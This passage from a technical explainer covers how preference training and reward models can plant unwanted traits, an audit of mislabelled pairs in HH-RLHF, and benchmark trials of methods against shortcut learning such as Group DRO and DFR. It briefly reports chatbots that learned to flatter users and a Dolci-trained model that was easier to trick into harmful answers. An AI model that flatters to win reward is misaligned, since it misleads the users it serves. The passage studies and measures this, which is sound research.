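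*P*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *P*₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore makes high-reward answers more probable, and a small β makes the change larger.

Now suppose the reward is a sum of separate parts, ln *c*₁ + ln *c*₂ + …, one for each property of an answer. One part, ln *c*ᵤ, rewards an unwanted property such as flattery. An instruction that asks for flattery already makes flattering answers more probable before training:

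ln *P*₀(*y* | *x*, instruction) − ln *P*₀(*y* | *x*) ≈ λ ln *c*ᵤ(*x*, *y*).

Training then has to add only the remainder, (1/β − λ) ln *c*ᵤ. If training on the reward would raise the odds of flattery eightfold, and the instruction already raises them sixfold, the model has to learn to raise them only by a further factor of 8/6, or about 1.3. When the developer removes the instruction, only that smaller increase remains. Subtracting a flattery score from the reward, adding a flattery direction to the model's activity during training, or removing flattering examples from the data should have a similar effect.

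Bhalla and colleagues tested all four methods by planting traits, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, in 5% of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Each method substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for traits that affected the whole answer. The formula assumes that the properties are independent, but the lost capitals in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that they are not fully separable in practice.

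### How choices become a reward

The reward often comes from people's choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, so the label is a preference and not an example to copy. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. The usual formula for the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)),

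with the same function σ as in logistic regression. The loss for one choice is −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

When the score is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected answers can gain weight, even if it is not the reason for the choice. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time and length is the only feature available. The best-fitting model scores the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher.

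Training a chatbot on that reward can exaggerate the preference. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a short or a long version of an answer. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the long version by e^0.85 ≈ 2.3, so the chatbot gives it 70% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4,800, and the chatbot almost never gives the short version.

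Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln[*P*\*(*y* | *x*)/*P*₀(*y* | *x*)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when you compare two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the loss and trains the chatbot directly on the choices. The chatbot can pick up the same unintended features with or without a separate reward model.

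### Length, style and flattery

Bhalla and colleagues cite reports of chatbots that learned to overuse formatting or flatter users, including OpenAI's 2025 account of flattery in GPT-4o. They also cite an extra loss term that other researchers proposed in 2024 to stop answers from growing longer during preference training.

Their own method looks for such features before training starts. They run the chosen and rejected answers through a sparse autoencoder and test which features differ between the two groups more than chance would explain. They applied it to Dolci, a widely used open collection of preferences. A model trained on Dolci gave flattering answers and was easier to trick into giving harmful ones than before preference training.

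A feature found this way is only a candidate, like the codes on the scanned documents. It can be hard to say which features are unintended. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, and annotators may like a polite tone for its own sake. Flattery is a clearer case, because even accurately recorded annotator choices can be a poor proxy for how useful an answer is.

### Errors in the preference data

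Preference labels can also simply be wrong, as in the chatbot benchmarks that Land and Bikel audited. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

For each pair, the researchers found the 15 most similar prompts in the dataset. They used a language model to estimate the probability of the recorded choice, first on its own and then after showing the model one of the similar pairs with its label. If the examples made the recorded choice much less probable, the label conflicted with how people had chosen in similar conversations. A large rise was also suspicious, because it mostly occurred when the model had given the recorded choice a very low probability at first.

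The team flagged the 5.3% of training pairs with the most unusual changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each one with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged 32.4% of the flagged labels to be wrong, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs. In some of the mislabelled pairs, annotators had preferred an evasive answer to a useful one, or harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

These rates depend heavily on which model judges the pairs. When the researchers gave the suspicious test pairs to three models from different companies, all three agreed on only 48%. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Some of the remaining cases may be real differences of opinion about how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and no new human annotators reviewed them.

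Song and colleagues also trained a model with DPO and tracked how it handled the suspect labels. Late in training, it ranked the recorded choice higher in 71% of clean pairs but in only 41% of those the judge had called wrong. It therefore disagreed with most of the suspect labels, presumably because it had learned from similar pairs with better labels. Based on the experiments with random label noise, this is the expected result for scattered errors that a model has not memorised.

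Correcting the labels raised accuracy on the full test set only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.0%. On 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had reversed, deleting all the flagged training pairs raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5%, a difference of five pairs. These figures come from one training run for each version of the data, although repeating the last part of training with five random seeds gave a similar gain for the corrected labels.

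Like confident learning, this audit can miss consistent errors. If annotators regularly preferred flattery, the similar pairs would show the same preference.

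## Trials of methods meant to prevent shortcuts

Like inoculation prompting, many methods for preventing shortcuts in classifiers require developers to know in advance what to prevent, though some need this knowledge only for tuning the settings. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. Its preprint (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of them into three families, which change the training data, change what the network represents, or correct a model after training. Researchers usually compare the methods on a few benchmarks, of which Waterbirds is among the best known.

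### The Waterbirds benchmark

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these images, as often as the shortcut matched the label in the worked example. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so whether a model recognises them hardly affects its average accuracy. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy.

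In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Anyone who uses the validation images and their group labels to choose a model's settings therefore has information about the shortcut that the training set barely provides.

### Changing the weight of each group

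Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If *L*ᵢ is the average loss in group *i*, training minimises max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …). Group DRO needs a group label, here the bird and the background, for every training image.

Switching all the attention to whichever group is worst at each step can make training unstable. The algorithm instead gives each group a weight *q*ᵍ, and updates it as

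*q*ᵍ ← *q*ᵍ e^(η*L*ᵍ) / (sum of the same product over all groups),

where η controls how fast the weights move. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. Each update multiplies the second group's relative weight by e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would give it 73% of the total weight.

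This scheme can fail when a large network memorises the minority images. All the training losses are then close to zero, so the weights have little effect, and the network may still use the background to classify new images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes two countermeasures from the original work. One is to penalise large weights in the network heavily or stop training early. The other is to add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group counts for more even when the network fits both equally well.

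A simpler approach is to discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that, for very large networks, this works better than giving minority examples more weight. But it wastes data. A balanced version of Waterbirds would contain only 4 × 56 = 224 training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2022, called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

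1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Collect a smaller set with equal numbers from every group, preferably of images that the network has not trained on.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that one on the balanced set.

Only the balanced set needs group labels. In the original experiments, a set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to those of Group DRO.

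The last layer only adds up features from the earlier layers. If retraining it makes the network recognise waterbirds on land, the earlier layers must already have supplied features that distinguish the birds. In such cases, the network learned the core feature during ordinary training but gave it too little weight. This agrees with the earlier evidence that networks can represent a complex image while basing their answers on a simple one.

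Many networks in these trials had first trained on ImageNet, which contains dozens of kinds of birds, so their useful features may not have come from the unbalanced data. A network may also have useful features even when retraining its last layer fails. For example, Delzer and Bender retrained last layers on only 32 images, eight from each group, taken from the original training set. Most of their networks already classified these images perfectly, so the loss was near zero and the last layer hardly changed.

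### Guessing which examples are in the minority

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, does not use group labels in training. A developer trains a first model briefly, finds the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. The first model tends to learn the shortcut early, so its mistakes should be mostly minority examples. If it misclassified exactly the 240 minority images in Waterbirds, showing each of them 19 times would make both backgrounds about equally common for each kind of bird.

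Mislabelled examples also count as errors when the first model's prediction differs from the label. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, and the first model misses 400 minority images and 200 mislabelled ones. If each missed image appears 20 times in the second round, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 19%. This method could therefore be a poor choice for a dataset with many label errors, such as RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents.

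The developer must also decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. In the usual evaluations, researchers choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which still requires group labels.

### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, take a different approach. An ordinary classifier learns *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier learns *P*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the input given the label, and then uses Bayes' rule:

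*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *y*) × *P*(*y*).

The text classifier is a language model trained to predict each comment word by word after a marker for its class. It runs once on a new comment with each marker and chooses the class that makes the whole comment most probable. The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which is trained to predict the noise added to a picture. It adds noise to a new image 100 times, predicts that noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error.

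An ordinary classifier can get a low loss from the background alone, but a generative one also has to model the bird, because the bird is part of the image. Li and colleagues trained both kinds on five benchmarks without information about the shortcuts, and chose settings by accuracy on data like the training data. The last two columns give accuracy on a new hospital for the tissue slides, on the worst region in a later period for the satellite images, and on the worst group for the other benchmarks.

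| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy, ordinary training | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Accuracy on the hard test, ordinary training | Accuracy on the hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair in photographs of faces) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (cancer in tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
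| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did much better on Waterbirds, but it made about twice as many mistakes overall on CivilComments. Ordinary training with equal class weights reached 58.1% accuracy on CivilComments' worst group while keeping overall accuracy at 90.1%. On CelebA, the same method came within half a percentage point of the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy. Generative classifiers are also slow, taking 200 runs of the network to classify one bird, which Li and colleagues call impractical for now.

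Model size did not explain the generative classifiers' gains, since larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds and the generative model was smaller than the ordinary one on CivilComments. Training an ordinary text classifier to predict the words of each comment as well as its label didn't help either. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same design. The gradients fit the proposed explanation better. In the ordinary classifier, majority examples soon stopped producing much gradient, as gradient starvation predicts, while in the generative classifier majority and minority examples went on producing similar amounts.

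The image version used an encoder pretrained on other pictures. When a simple encoder fitted to each dataset replaced it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the figure for ordinary training. The simple encoder did better than the pretrained one on the tissue slides.

Generative classifiers can't help with every shortcut. A perfect model of *P*(*x* | *y*), put through Bayes' rule, gives the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy. In the worked example where the shortcut was right 95% of the time and the core feature 85%, a perfect generative classifier would therefore follow the shortcut too. Generative classifiers can do better on Waterbirds because the bird always determines the label, so the ideal rule doesn't need the background.

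Li and colleagues found the same limit in a linear model. Their generative method weights each feature by the distance between its two class averages, divided by its variance within a class. Suppose the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the shortcut is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the weights are 2/0.15² ≈ 89 for the core feature and 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 for the shortcut. If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, not far above the shortcut's 4.4. In their simulations, this change made the generative method less accurate than logistic regression, both overall and on minority examples.

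### Why the rankings change

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, also tested methods on Waterbirds without group labels, but they used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Their own method, MARLA, starts from the examples the network handles badly. It finds the directions in which those examples' last-layer features vary most, and corrects the network's output only along those directions.

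| Method, without group labels | Worst-group accuracy, trained from scratch (Li and colleagues) | Worst-group accuracy, pretrained (Gourabathina and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 69.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 71.2% |
| DFR with balanced classes | 31.6% | 89.0% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | – |
| MARLA | – | 90.1% |

Pretraining more than doubled the score for ordinary training and moved DFR from last place to nearly the best. DFR probably improved because it reweights existing features, and 4,795 images may be too few to learn good ones. The two DFR scores may come from different procedures, though. Li and colleagues' version amounted to weighting the classes equally in training. If the pretrained networks' last layers were fitted to Waterbirds' validation images, balancing the classes would have balanced the backgrounds too.

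The choice of settings matters almost as much. The original paper on Just Train Twice reported 86.7% on Waterbirds with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, while Gourabathina and colleagues got 71.2% with settings chosen without group labels. Those figures come from different teams, but Gourabathina and colleagues also tested both ways of choosing settings on a registry of heart patients. Just Train Twice scored 67.2% on the worst group without group labels and 90.2% with them. Ordinary training scored 93.3%, so on these data the method lowered worst-group accuracy in both cases.

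Group labels are less useful when there are very few minority examples for validation. Delzer and Bender built training collections of 1,000 images in which the shortcut agreed with one or both classes 98% of the time. Each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. With two images, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a model that relies on the shortcut gets minority images right 30% of the time, it has a 9% chance of getting both right. A developer who tried 50 settings would almost certainly find one with a perfect score, if the results were independent. In one of their experiments, a correction in the first layer of the network did best on the validation images, but a correction in the sixth did best on the test images.

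Their comparison included counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits each image until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the object itself has changed. If only the background or another irrelevant property has changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four of their nine test sets.

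| Task and shortcut | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Blond hair; gender | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour tint from the hospital | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the best accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine sets, but it lowered accuracy for the worst group on one set of tissue images. The comparison favoured CFKD because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods weren't given. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. The researchers put Group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage by applying Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut and giving DFR no new images. DFR did best on the follicle set, which had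 93 training images in its smallest group instead of eight. The researchers didn't test the methods on Waterbirds, so their results don't contradict the high scores there.

### Larger and more varied pretraining data

Some researchers expect that broad enough pretraining will make these methods unnecessary. If the training images show cows on beaches, in barns and on ships, grass predicts "cow" less well. Li and colleagues write that, before their work, only more diverse training data had led to significant progress against distribution shift.

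The rise from 32.2% to 69.1% on Waterbirds supports this view, as do the audits of RVL-CDIP and ImageNet, in which general-purpose models depended less than specialised ones on the stamped codes and the old labelling errors. A general-purpose model that classifies documents from the names of the categories has had no chance to learn which codes go with which label.

Pretraining helped much less on other benchmarks. In the same two studies, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on CelebA was 50.5% from scratch and 57.6% with pretraining. On CivilComments it rose from 53.3% to 63.2%, but another table in Gourabathina and colleagues' paper gives 48.0% for ordinary training on that benchmark, which would mean no gain. In a preliminary test by Li and colleagues, a network pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on CelebA still did worse on the minority than a generative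 classifier with the same overall accuracy. ImageNet is far smaller than the datasets used to train today's largest models, so these results can't rule out that much broader pretraining would help more.

Much of the recent evidence from larger models suggests that fine-tuning is the stage most vulnerable to shortcuts. Donut learned to use the stamped codes despite its pretraining, and the large X-ray models still responded to unrelated findings. Pretraining data also contain correlations that can serve as shortcuts, such as those between subject matter and camera settings in web collections. More data weakens a shortcut only if the new examples break the link between the cue and the label.

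Making a model larger without giving it more varied data seems to help little. Li and colleagues found that larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds or the tissue slides. Larger generative classifiers did better on satellite images and comments, but on slides from the new hospital, the larger model did worse than one less than a fifth of its size.

The evidence suggests that broad pretraining gives a model better features, but the labelled examples used afterwards still influence which ones it relies on. Using a general model without fine-tuning avoids the shortcuts of a particular dataset, but not the ones the model learned during pretraining.

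### When nobody has named the shortcut

A high worst-group score on Waterbirds shows that a method can make a network rely less on the background, given the information the experimenters supplied. This is useful to a hospital that already knows its scanners tint the images. But the score covers only the groups that someone thought to define, so a model with 90% accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups might still fail on birds in flight.

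Protecting the known groups can even harm an unknown one. Suppose a developer has labels for groups A and B but not for C, the three are equally common, and two models are available:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 12% | 40% |

Ordinary training would prefer the first model, which has the lower average error. Group DRO, applied to A and B, would choose the second, because its highest error on a known group is 12%, compared with 20% for the first. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one group whose omission either leaves the ordinary model among the best choices for Group DRO or allows Group DRO to choose a model that is worse for the omitted group. The theorem doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

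Their experiments gave mixed results. On chest X-rays, they gave Group DRO only the patients' race and then scored it on combinations of race and gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training, so even partial group information helped a great deal. On the heart registry, they used only age groups to choose settings and scored the models on combinations of age and sex. Of the 15 alternatives to ordinary training, 13 did worse, and the other two did better by less than the variation between runs.

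A developer could instead search for unknown groups automatically. Delzer and Bender tried this with spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heat map for every image and clusters images with similar maps. The method found the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. For smiling faces with a watermark, only 20% of the images it placed in one minority group belonged there. It never produced usable groups for gender in the pictures of blond people.

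In some of its failures, the program may have found other shortcuts. In the tissue images, it picked out a few slides with a black bar across them, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In the pictures of blond people, it often grouped the images by background colour, which suggests that the background also predicted hair colour in that small sample. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either cue, so they couldn't measure whether any of the five methods had reduced the networks' reliance on it.
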